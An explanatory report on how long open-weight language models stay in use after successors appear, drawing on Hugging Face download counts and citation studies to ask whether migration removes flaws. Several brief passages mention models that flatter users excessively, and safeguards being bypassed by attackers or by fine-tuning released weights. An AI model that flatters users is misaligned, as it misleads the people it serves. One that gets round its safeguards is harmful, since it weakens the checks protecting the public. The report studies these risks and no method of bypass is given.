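# How Long Old Open-Weight AI Models Stay in Use, and Whether Moving to Newer Versions Corrects Their Flaws

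## Open-weight versions, successors and the idea of correction by migration

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such models, and most of them follow one version with another. Users can move to the newer version or keep the earlier one indefinitely, and the developer cannot make them switch. If the earlier version has a flaw, such as a readiness to help with dangerous requests, the developer can train it out of the next release. That correction reaches only the people who adopt the new release, so its effect depends on how many users move, how soon they do, and who stays behind.

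A language model calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers used as multipliers in that calculation, and there are often billions of them. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and later rounds of training shape how the model answers questions and which requests it refuses. When training ends, the weights stop changing. They contain both the model's knowledge and its flaws, usually spread so widely that an engineer cannot remove a flaw the way a programmer would fix a line of code. The usual remedy is more training, which produces a new set of weights and therefore a new version.

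Publishing a model's weights means putting the files on a public site under a licence that lets others use them. Open source in the strict sense also requires, among other things, the training code and information about the data. OpenAI, which does not publish the weights of most of its models, did so in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the two models were designed for teams that want to run and customize them on their own infrastructure or with hosting providers. At two bytes per weight, a model of 20 billion weights takes up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Anyone who has the files has the model, which runs without any connection to the company that trained it.

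### How a published model reaches its users

Most published models pass through a hub, a website where developers upload model files and other people download them. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest hub, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Anyone can upload, so the developer's original sits beside many altered copies. Individuals and small groups quantize a new model (store it at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware), adapt it, and upload the result under their own names. According to Hugging Face, these intermediaries now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. People who get a model from an intermediary may never visit the developer's page, so they may miss a warning posted there.

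Some users never download the weights and instead buy access from a hosted service, a company that runs the model on its own machines and charges for use. The host chooses which versions to offer and can drop an old one, so to the customer a hosted open-weight model can seem much like a closed one. Unlike with a closed model, however, the original developer does not make that choice, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another host or download the weights.

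The remaining route is self-hosting, which might suit a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building, a firm that has built a model into a product, or a hobbyist with a gaming graphics card. A self-hosted model can run without anyone outside knowing. The hub's download counts are an unreliable measure of this use, because one download may supply a thousand machines, and an automated test system may fetch the same small model repeatedly without adding a user.

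### Versions, successors and derivatives

A released model becomes a superseded version when its developer publishes a newer model, called its successor, that is meant for the same use. A new, very large model therefore does not supersede a small one that people chose because it fits on a phone.

A derivative is a model that someone makes from the weights of another, called the base model, by training those weights further on new examples (a fine-tune), adding a small file of extra weights (an adapter), or compressing them. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 113,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's count in March 2026, and over 200,000 including every model whose maker tagged it with the Qwen name. When a new Qwen model is released, each existing derivative stays on its old base model until someone redoes the work on the new one.

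The installed base of a version is the number of copies in use at a given time. How widely a flaw persists depends on the installed base, which is hard to observe because most of the available figures record new activity. A version can disappear from the download charts while its installed base barely shrinks.

Users who leave an old version can move to the developer's own successor (replacement) or to another company's model (displacement), and both happen. Hugging Face credited DeepSeek's run of releases (V3, R1, V3.2) with keeping the company competitive as challengers emerged, and found that organizations that stop updating tend to lose share quickly. Within one year, Hugging Face's list of most-liked models changed from mostly American models, especially Meta's Llama family, to an international mix led by DeepSeek-R1.

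Whether migration corrects a flaw may depend heavily on which model users move to, although their destination makes no difference to the old version's usage curve. A developer that knows what was wrong with its last model can train against that fault and test for it. A rival had no particular reason to do so, and its model may lack the fault by luck, share it, or have a worse one. Stagnant developers have also been found to lose share partly to domain-specific fine-tunes, but such a fine-tune may be derived from the model the user has just given up. If so, it keeps most of that model's behaviour, and the flaw may remain.

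### How a closed service retires a version

In a closed service, the developer keeps control of the weights. Users reach the model through an app or over the internet, and the developer can set a date and move everyone to a newer version.

In one clear case, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in 2026 after less than six months. It released the model in April, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026). By 17 September, Jin (2026) had reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию*, on the Russian site iXBT, that the model would disappear from ChatGPT on 14 October and that OpenAI was moving users to other models. By mid-September, some paying subscribers already had GPT-6 models in parts of ChatGPT. On 7 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began rolling out GPT-6 with a new interface, Intelligent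 UI, in ordinary chats on most paid plans, with free users due to follow from the next day. On 14 October, as announced, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and from the related products ChatGPT Work and Codex. The aggregator Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the notice.

Users don't have to agree to such a move, or even notice it. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on the corresponding current models, according to OpenAI. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on the company's developer forum, ShaggyBeats complained that a familiar setting now used a newer model, and that any notice was probably lost in a folder of promotional email.

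The 14 October notice left GPT-5.5 available only through the application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* pointed out that Codex users who sign in with a subscription lose the model, while those who use an API key keep it. A month later, GPT-5.5 was still not on OpenAI's list of announced API shutdowns, which included notices dated as late as 10 November. The only GPT-5.5 variant on the list was a preview for cybersecurity, with a shutdown date of 1 February 2027. GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, a version for life scientists, also remained in service.

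Closed services can also be slow to retire models. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires faster action, though it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the launch of GPT-5, restored it because, according to OpenAI (2026), some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work, and retired it there on 13 February 2026. Its API versions, one of them dated August 2024, remain available until 14 January 2027. Still, there is an end date, and a customer's fine-tune of an OpenAI model shuts down on the same schedule as its base model. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer, but that is also OpenAI's decision.

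Besides retiring a model entirely, a closed developer can repair it while people are using it. OpenAI's notes record two examples. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, four days after the last update listed in the notes. That June it rolled back a version of o4-mini within a week of deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Users did not have to do anything in either case.

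The ability to retrain or roll back a deployed model counts as a safety measure because some faults only show up in use, and the safeguards developers build in beforehand do fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its Second Key Update, found that skilled attackers get past safeguards around half the time when given ten attempts, and recommended combining safeguards in training and deployment with monitoring afterwards. Publishing the weights gives up most of that later protection, since the developer can neither monitor the copies nor change them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis governments commissioned after the Bletchley AI summit, reached a similar view. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, it found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

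OpenAI offers both hosted and open-weight models. If it found a fault in GPT-5.5, it could remove the model from ChatGPT in a day. If it found the same fault in gpt-oss-20b, it could publish a corrected model, ask hubs and hosts to take down the old one, and publicize the problem, but every copy already on a private disk would keep working as before.

### Two hypotheses about what happens next

The remaining option is correction by migration, in which use of a flawed version falls because its users move to one without the flaw, even though nobody withdraws the old version. There are two plausible accounts of how well this works.

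On the optimistic account, old flaws fade as users move to better versions. Newer models tend to be more capable for the same money, and people who switch for speed or accuracy get the safety fix too, even if they don't care about the flaw. The pace of the field seems to support this. Research cited by Hugging Face found that engagement with an open model on its hub tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If use falls off about as quickly as engagement does, a flawed version is a problem for only months.

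On the pessimistic account, flawed versions persist in niches. A downloaded model does not expire. It may be part of a working product or the base for a fine-tune that somebody paid for, and the person who installed it may have changed jobs. Users were reluctant to leave GPT-4o even though OpenAI could withdraw it and offered a replacement in the same window. People who host their own models face no such pressure to switch. On this view, the six-week figure reflects where new attention goes and has little bearing on the copies already running.

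The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since one is mostly about the average user and the other about those slowest to switch. Most use could move to newer versions within a year while a few per cent stayed on the old one for five. That would be good enough if the flaw were clumsy summaries, but if the old model gave usable help with a serious crime, the remaining few per cent of use might account for nearly all of the harm.

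### When migration corrects a flaw

Migration corrects a flaw to the extent that users leave the old version, the successor lacks the flaw, and the users who stay are not the ones for whom the flaw matters most.

Departure from the old version is the condition people usually measure, but they usually measure it indirectly. It requires a fall in the installed base, including derivatives. A fall in downloads, or in the number of people discussing the model, is weaker evidence.

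A successor may also have the flaw, even when the developer knows about it. OpenAI reverted its over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025. On 29 October 2026, several generations later, it was again adjusting a model, GPT-6, to reduce overly flattering language. According to release notes reproduced by Releasebot, the change at first covered only free users, subscribers to the cheaper Go plan and a fallback model on the higher plans. Some flaws come from the way developers train models in general, and others from publishing the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on open-weight AI, stresses that outsiders can fine-tune a released model to bypass its safeguards, and they can do the same to a successor with published weights.

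The easiest condition to overlook is who stays on the old version, because people do not leave at random. Someone who wants a model that refuses nothing has a reason to keep the version that refuses least, and more reason if its successor has firmer refusals. Others stay because they lack the staff to test a replacement or do not know that one exists, and they may also struggle to notice when the old model goes wrong.

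A little arithmetic shows how the conditions interact. Let s be the share of the old version's use that stays on it. Let k be how much harm the flaw does per unit of use among those who stay, relative to the average across all the original users. Let r be the harm the flaw does in the successor relative to the old version, so that 0 means the flaw is gone and 1 means nothing has changed. If total use by the original users stays constant and everyone who leaves goes to the successor, the fraction of the original harm that remains is

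remaining harm = s·k + (1 − s·k)·r

Suppose 90 per cent of use moves (s = 0.1), which most observers would call a nearly complete migration. If the successor is free of the flaw (r = 0) and those who stay are typical of all users (k = 1), 10 per cent of the harm remains, in line with the fall in usage. If the successor only halves the flaw, 55 per cent remains. If the successor is free of the flaw but the flaw does five times the average harm among those who stay, 50 per cent remains. If both problems occur together, 75 per cent remains.

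These values are invented, and the formula ignores newcomers who start using the old version. It also treats every departure as a move to the successor, when some users will go to a rival's model with a different r. Of the three quantities, k is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what people do with copies that nobody else can see.

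## What download counts show about older models

Download counts are the most plentiful evidence on how long older open-weight models stay in use. Hugging Face publishes a count for every public model, and researchers have collected these counts over several years. People and automated systems keep downloading older versions in large numbers for a year or more after a successor appears, and in several model families the older version still has more total downloads. But Hugging Face counts file requests, which can far exceed or fall far below the number of people using a model.

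### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model on the hub is a folder of files, which Hugging Face calls a repository. A large model's weights may fill thirty files, and the folder also holds smaller files such as config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. Counting every file would make a model split into thirty files look thirty times as popular as a model in one. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company avoids this by counting only requests for certain files, which it calls query files.

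The hub's server adds one to a model's download count each time a program requests one of the model's query files. By default, the query files are config.json and three similar files, but the makers of a software library can register others. For models in the NeMo library's format, for example, every file ending in .nemo counts. The server counts both GET requests, which fetch the file itself, and HEAD requests, which fetch only a description of it, such as its size and version.

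Because download counts include HEAD requests, they can rise without anyone downloading a model's weights. Software that keeps a local copy of a model commonly sends a HEAD request when it starts, to check that the copy is current, and this adds one to the count. A machine that restarts every night could add thirty downloads a month while running the same copy it fetched a year ago. This is partly an advantage for studying old versions, because the count includes some continuing use as well as new adoption.

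Hugging Face makes an exception for GGUF, a single-file format that many people use to run quantized copies on their own computers, and counts each GGUF file downloaded as a separate download. Most people take one file from a repository, but someone who copies a whole repository of twenty quantized versions adds twenty downloads.

Hugging Face counts downloads without identifying who made them. Its *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one IP address fetches within five minutes counts as a single dataset download. The company's rules for models don't mention such grouping, and its *Hub documentation* warns that download figures can count the same user more than once. To find out how many separate users its models have, an organization must buy an add-on to an enterprise plan.

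### Where the count goes wrong

Automated testing probably inflates the counts most. Software teams run tests whenever someone changes their code, often on a machine with nothing stored on it, so a test that loads a model must download it again. A team whose tests downloaded a model 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month without anyone using the model outside the tests. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models by two researchers at Interconnects AI, lists test pipelines, bots and repeated downloads among the limitations of its data. The counts for small models are inflated most, since those models are easy to load. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model of 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one of 400 billion. They also suspect that developers test a whole architecture by loading one small model that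 has it, which would inflate the counts of some models that hardly anybody uses.

A plausible example from their list of the most downloaded models under 1 billion parameters is pythia-160m, with 13.4 million downloads. The research group EleutherAI published it in 2023 for studying how language models learn, so tests and repeated research runs seem a likelier explanation for that total than millions of users. Some inflation may also be deliberate, since users sometimes download a model many times to boost its count, according to the tracking site AI World.

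Download totals are much lower when repeat downloads are removed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the weekly download history of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted 2.2 billion downloads. AI World cites the paper as a source of deduplicated figures, which count each user once per model. The hub's ordinary count, which includes repeat downloads, recorded 1.55 billion for a single small model in seven months of 2026. The periods and methods differ, but user growth could hardly explain so large a gap.

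Other errors make the count too low. Lambert and Brand point out that a large private deployment may register as one download, and that cloud companies may serve customers from their own stored copy. Some users get models from other hubs, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Hugging Face also misses some downloads from its own site. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a program that fetches the weights without requesting a query file does not raise the count, and a repository with no recognized query file can show zero downloads however many people use it.

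Re-uploads cause a different problem, because the hub credits each download to whoever uploaded that copy. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), a machine-run audit of the hub's statistics, traced copies and derivatives back to their original models. In September 2026, other people's uploads received 70 per cent of the downloads of Mistral's models and their derivatives, compared with 38 per cent for Qwen and 8 per cent for OpenAI. These figures need confirmation by human researchers, but if they are roughly right, Mistral's own pages record less than a third of the demand for its models.

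It is unclear whether these errors make old versions look more or less popular than they are. Automated traffic probably inflates the counts for old versions, because a test script usually contains the name of a particular model and people have little reason to change it while the test works. Private deployments have the opposite effect, because they are the copies most likely to stay in use for years, and the hub may record no activity from them after the first day.

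### Totals, monthly counts and copies in use

Download figures cover different periods. A cumulative total adds up every counted request since a model's release. The number most visitors see on a model's page covers only the past 30 days, as does the public data field named "downloads". Friedman warns in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* against mistaking that field for an all-time figure.

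A cumulative total cannot fall when people stop using a model, which gives older versions a built-in advantage. Suppose one version received 5 million downloads a month for 20 months and then, after its successor appeared, half a million a month for four months. Its total is 102 million. If the successor received 10 million a month over those four months, its total is 40 million. The old version looks more than twice as popular even though the new one gets twenty times its current downloads. (These numbers are invented.)

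Monthly counts avoid that problem, but they are noisier. The hub sometimes records delayed downloads on a single day, according to documentation that The Stochastic Parrot quotes. In July 2026, users of Hugging Face's forum reported in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the all-time counters of several models had fallen from one day to the next. A reply advised treating a negative difference as a revision of the counter. A monthly figure calculated by subtracting one all-time total from another may therefore reflect a correction.

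Neither figure shows how many copies are in use, because Hugging Face records only some new installations and does not record when people delete a copy or stop running it. A high monthly count for an old version is good evidence that people or software still request it, but a low count does not show that people have stopped using it.

### Old and new versions side by side

*The ATOM Report* has the most useful data for comparing versions. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding models that do not produce text, such as image generators. Hugging Face gave them monthly download figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. From early July 2025 they recorded Hugging Face's public download totals every day, and from August they added each month's increase to the earlier monthly series.

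Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the series only up to August 2025, so the later data still includes them. Their filter used the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of a set of values. If a model had between 10,000 and 20,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the range would be 10,000, and the usual form of the rule would count a day above 45,000 (the upper figure plus 2.5 times the range) as an outlier. This filter catches sudden bursts, but it cannot catch an automated system that fetches a model at a steady rate every day, because that traffic becomes part of the normal level.

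Lambert and Brand's separate snapshot from 23 May 2026 lists the most downloaded models in each size class. The table below gives its download totals for several pairs of versions, along with each model's release month and average downloads (the total divided by the model's age).

| Version | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | July 2023 | 31.2 million | 0.9 million |
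| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | April 2024 | 42.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | December 2023 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | May 2024 | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.9 million |
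| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8.8 million | 0.7 million |

The older version has roughly twice its successor's total downloads in the Mistral and Qwen pairs, and nearly three times in the DeepSeek pair. Its head start probably explains only some of this, because the older version also has the higher monthly average. Users evidently did not automatically choose the developer's new release. R1's average may be misleading, since the model attracted enormous attention in its first weeks and an early surge permanently raises the average.

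The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, by contrast, has more than three and a half times the downloads of its Llama 3 predecessor, so a successor can take over quickly. Meta published Llama 3.1 only three months after Llama 3. A successor may take over more easily when the old version has had little time to spread, but one case cannot establish that.

Downloads of Qwen's other sizes are also less one-sided. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in matching sizes, which allows six comparisons. The older generation leads at about 1.5 billion parameters (175 million downloads against 39.4 million), at 7 to 8 billion and at 14 billion. Qwen3 leads at the smallest size (108 million against 42.9 million) and at 32 billion (34.1 million against 22.2 million). The two are level at 3 to 4 billion if the downloads of Qwen3-4B and its later update are combined. Results differed this much between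 sizes even with the same developer and release schedule, so looking at only one size could mislead a reader about whether users move to successors.

None of these averages shows what users are choosing now. Lambert and Brand have a measure that partly deals with the problem, the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. For a model m of size class b, t days after its release,

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

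where D is the model's cumulative downloads by that day and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total that models of the same size class had reached at the same age. A score of 1 means that the model is level with the tenth-best performer. Using the tenth place keeps one runaway success from distorting the standard. Because every model faces others at the same age, a head start no longer matters. The measure stops at 365 days, however, so it cannot show how a two-year-old model is doing.

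The raw counts behind RAM are more helpful here because they give a model's total downloads at several dates, which shows how fast the total was rising before and after a successor came out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026, when the earlier model was about 80 days old. K2 Thinking gained roughly 370,000 downloads between its 60th and 90th days, then about 300,000 over the next 90 days, or 100,000 every 30 days. People were still downloading the old version, but at a rate about 70 per cent lower. K2.5 was downloaded 10.4 million times in its first 90 days, more than seven times K2 Thinking's total after 180 days. Users moving from the old version cannot account for most of those downloads unless they each downloaded the new model many times.

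GLM 4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had a similar but milder decline. It gained about 347,000 downloads between days 30 and 60, and 194,000 between days 60 and 90. Its successor, GLM-5, appeared in February 2026, around day 50.

The successors may not have caused both declines, since interest in a model can fade without a replacement. MiniMax M2.1 gained 195,000 downloads in its first two weeks and only 51,000 in the next sixteen days, when no successor was available yet. Interest can also stay strong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained 10.3 million downloads in its first 90 days, 11.2 million in the next 90, and about 16 million in the 111 days after that, up to the snapshot. All the models in these comparisons have more than 100 billion parameters, too many for most people who run models at home, so their users may behave differently from the users of a 7-billion-parameter model.

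A single jump in these download counts does not necessarily mean that use changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release, and Lambert and Brand list it among the models that underperformed. Less than three months later, their snapshot puts it at 16 million, fourth in its size class. The increase could equally well have come from a large new group of users or from one company's servers downloading the model around the clock, and nobody can tell which from the count.

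### What happened to Llama's downloads after Qwen overtook it

Meta's Llama family is the best test of whether downloads stop once a family loses its lead. In Lambert and Brand's monthly series, Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million cumulative downloads against 323.7 million. By March 2026, Llama had reached 476.0 million. Llama was therefore downloaded 152.3 million times in the six months after it lost first place, nearly a third of its total since the series began.

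That is about 25 million a month, whereas Llama averaged no more than 15 million over the 22 months before Qwen overtook it. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because Lambert and Brand filtered spikes out of most of the earlier period but not the later one, and because the use of open models was growing everywhere. Still, the distortion would have to be very large to make a collapse in downloads look like an increase of two thirds.

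Most of the 152 million downloads probably went to models that were more than a year old. Meta released little in this period, and its newest family, Llama 4, dated from April 2025. In the May 2026 snapshot, sixteen older Llama models rank among the ten most downloaded in their size classes, but no Llama 4 model does. Llama 4 also did not suit many existing users, because its smallest model has 109 billion parameters. Someone running Llama-3.1-8B on a single graphics card had no newer Llama of that size, and could only keep the old model or switch to a competitor's.

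The family totals and the snapshot come from different data series, so adding or subtracting between them is not meaningful. The sixteen Llama models in the snapshot total about 537 million downloads, more than the monthly series shows for the whole family in March. The snapshot includes almost three more months of downloads, which explains part of the difference, and the filtering of the older data may explain some of the rest.

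Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. That seems right for the comparison they care most about, between Chinese and American developers, but it is doubtful for old versions. By August 2025 no Llama model remained among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, yet Llama still received millions of downloads. Either people who self-host kept using Llama long after customers of hosted services had left it, or automated systems produced much of the download traffic, or both.

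More recent figures suggest a slow decline in downloads of Meta's models. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, citing a Hugging Face report published on 14 August 2026, puts Meta's downloads in 2026 at 227 million, or about 30 million a month. An audit by The Stochastic Parrot, which also counts downloads of other people's copies and derivatives of Meta's models, found 50.7 million over 30 days in September 2025 and 40.8 million a year later, a fall of 19 per cent. Total downloads of the language models in the audit rose 2.8-fold over that year, so Meta's share fell from roughly 16 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

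Meta's models lost about a fifth of their downloads in a year, but their market share fell by more than two thirds, and most of that fall came from growth in downloads of other models. A reader who saw only the market share might assume that two thirds of the users had left. The difference matters for judging whether migration corrects flaws, because a flaw in an old version does harm in proportion to how much people use that version, regardless of how many users other models gain.

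Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. In the September count, only weeks later, Meta's downloads were still below their level of a year earlier. The audit's figure combines all of Meta's models, so it does not show whether Llama users switched to Muse Glimmer. If Muse Glimmer accounts for a noticeable part of the 40.8 million downloads, Llama downloads have fallen by more than 19 per cent.

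### The age of the most downloaded models

The most downloaded models on the hub, across all types, are old. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022. Some of the thirteen may be older, because the hub only began storing creation dates in March 2022 and gives that date to everything uploaded earlier.

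How surprising this is depends on the period the ranking covers. If it counts lifetime downloads, the absence of 2026 models is almost guaranteed, because they had at most seven months to catch up with models that had been accumulating downloads for four years or more. If it counts only downloads during those seven months, old models were in higher current demand than new ones, which would be a much stronger result.

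There is no such doubt about the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which dates from 2021 and received 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find other sentences with a similar meaning, and many search tools load this one by default. Friedman's snapshot of 9 July 2026 shows 255.4 million downloads over the preceding 30 days. That is nearly a hundred every second, and more in one month than any language model in Lambert and Brand's snapshot had received in its lifetime. Nearly all of these downloads must come from programs that load the model each time they start.

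So a five-year-old model can remain in very heavy use when it does a narrow job adequately and other software depends on it. This model cannot answer a dangerous request because it does not write text. People who choose a chat model also care about improvements that hardly matter in a sentence-matching tool. According to the August report, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A ranking of the whole hub therefore consists mostly of small components, and the top-25 finding is weak evidence of how long people keep using a chatbot.

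Download counts show that a model's popularity can differ greatly from its use. Only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 with the most likes, which work like bookmarks or votes on Hugging Face. After five years, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, had nearly 19,000 in under three months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Someone who followed likes or news coverage would see users moving quickly from each release to the next and would miss the older models that are still widely downloaded.

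In its spring report, Hugging Face found that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. If a flaw were discovered in one of them, a notice on that model's page could reach many of the people still downloading it, though most requests come from programs, which would not read the notice.

For language models alone, Lambert and Brand's size classes give a better idea of age. The class of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which includes most of the models that run comfortably on one consumer graphics card, accounts for about a third of the downloads they track. In May 2026 the newest model in its top ten was Qwen3-8B, then almost thirteen months old, and the oldest was Llama-2-7b, at 34 months. Among models above 250 billion parameters, four of the top ten were less than six months old. Part of the difference comes from ranking by cumulative downloads, which makes it harder for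 new models to reach the top ten in a class where the established ones already have 30 million or more. It may also be that organizations able to run a model of 250 billion parameters have engineers who follow new releases, while many of the people who run a small one installed it once and had no reason to look again.

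## How quickly use of a model rises and falls

Researchers' use of a language model typically peaks within a few years of its release and then declines. This cycle has become much shorter. Models released in 2019 took about four years to reach their peak in scientific papers, while those released in 2023 took about a year and a half. Public discussion of a model dies down within weeks. Neither measure is a good guide to how long installed copies keep running, because papers and comments mostly come from people choosing a model or setting one up, and rarely from those who already have one working.

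### Defining time to peak and lifespan

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, defines two measures that work with any consistent record of use, such as papers or downloads. Let u(τ) be a model's use at age τ, the time since its release. The time to peak is the age at which u is highest. The lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak during which use stays at or above a chosen fraction θ of its highest level:

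lifespan(θ) = τ⁺ − τ⁻

That period begins at age τ⁻ and ends at age τ⁺. Trišović sets θ to one half unless stated otherwise.

DeepSeek-OCR, a model of 3 billion parameters that reads text in images, shows how the definitions apply to downloads. According to Lambert and Brand, it had 4.3 million downloads in its first 30 days, 5.1 million in the next 30 and 3.4 million in the 30 after that. Over the following three months it averaged 2.9 million per 30 days. The time to peak was therefore one to two months. The average for the last three months was still above half the peak, which is about 2.6 million, so the lifespan was probably longer than the six months recorded.

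Both measures compare a model's use only with its own use at other times. A model that falls from 10 million downloads a month to 4 million counts as having reached the end of its lifespan, while one that falls from 1,000 to 600 does not. The first still has several thousand times the downloads of the second, and a flaw in it could do far more harm. Trišović acknowledges that an absolute measure, such as the number of years in which at least a given number of papers use a model, could lead to different conclusions.

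### Use in scientific papers

Trišović's study covers 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023, from early ones such as RoBERTa and T5 to GPT-4 and Llama 2. Trišović used the academic index Semantic Scholar to find 108,514 papers that cite them. Many papers cite a model only as background, so Trišović used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to sort the citing sentences into mentions and uses. A paper counted as adopting a model if at least one sentence described using it to produce a result, and 22,504 papers met this test.

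Checked against hand-labelled sentences, the classifier found 57.6 per cent of the real uses and had a false positive rate of 6.0 per cent. The missed uses make the totals too low, but they should not change the shape of a model's curve much as long as the classifier misses about the same proportion every year.

For each model, Trišović divided the yearly counts by the count in its best year and fitted a parabola to the result. The top of the parabola gives the time to peak, and the points where it crosses half its height give the lifespan. For 57 models, the peak fell inside the period observed. Separate curves for each release year show how much sooner the newer models peaked:

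| Release year | Models in the fit | Years from release to peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 |

Across the individual models, each later release year was associated with a 27 per cent shorter time to peak use and a 23 per cent shorter lifespan. These reductions compound, so a model released three years after another would peak in about 40 per cent of the time the earlier one took.

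The study gives lifespans mostly as rates of change, but its curves allow a rough conversion into years. A parabola with a peak of 1 and a curvature coefficient of b stays above one half for 2√(0.5/b) years. The coefficient is 0.06 for the 2019 models and 0.45 for the 2023 models, which gives lifespans of about 5.8 and 2.1 years. By this estimate, use of a typical 2023 model would have dropped below half its peak about two and a half years after release.

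Fitting a parabola forces estimated use to fall exactly as fast as it rose, and ever more steeply until it reaches zero. Taken literally, the 2023 curve has all use ending three years after release, which is implausible. Trišović also tried more flexible curves and found peaks at similar ages, so the timing of the peaks seems fairly reliable. But a small group of users who stay for ten years would barely affect a parabola fitted to the first three years, so the study is little help in estimating how many such users there are.

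The results for 2023 are also the least certain, because each of those models has only three yearly observations, which a parabola can always fit exactly. When Trišović required at least three years of observable age, the annual reduction in time to peak fell from 27 to 23.5 per cent, and requiring four years lowered it to 17.9 per cent. Trišović considers this a modest weakening and argues that a purely statistical artefact would have pushed the figure towards zero. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but its speed remains uncertain, with estimates ranging from 18 to 27 per cent.

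Trišović excludes models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, because they had not yet peaked. This removes the models that were lasting longest, so Trišović treats the lifespan estimates as lower bounds. It could also exaggerate the trend, because a 2023 model that was going to peak after four years would be excluded, while a 2019 model that peaked after four years would be included. The effect is probably small, since Trišović classifies only three models as still rising, one of them from 2023.

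A more serious limitation is that once a model is part of a standard research tool, scientists may use it without citing it, much as they seldom cite their spreadsheet software. Trišović notes that this mainly shortens the measured lifespans of older, established models, so the true decline in lifespan from one release year to the next may be steeper than estimated. For correcting flaws, how long models stay in use matters more than how fast that time is shrinking, and uncited routine use could persist for years.

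The study's data cover only use in research, and use elsewhere may well last longer. A scientist who starts a project in 2025 can choose among the models available then, and reviewers may ask for a comparison with recent ones. A firm whose product already contains a model has no such regular occasion to choose again. The study is therefore good evidence about which models people choose for new projects, but much weaker evidence about how long models stay in existing products.

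Developers can't withdraw open-weight models, which could help them last longer than closed ones. Trišović found no clear effect of openness on lifespan, but could hardly have detected one, because 53 of the 55 models in the comparison of times to peak were open. Release year explained most of the variation in both measures, and size, architecture and type of developer added little. Fine-tunes may keep less of their peak use than general pretrained models do. Among models from before 2022, the ten that kept the largest share of their peak use in 2025 were all general pretrained models.

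Trišović considers the permanence of open weights an advantage because researchers can rerun an old experiment on the same model years later. However, the archived copies also preserve any flaws the model had.

### What the six-week figure measures

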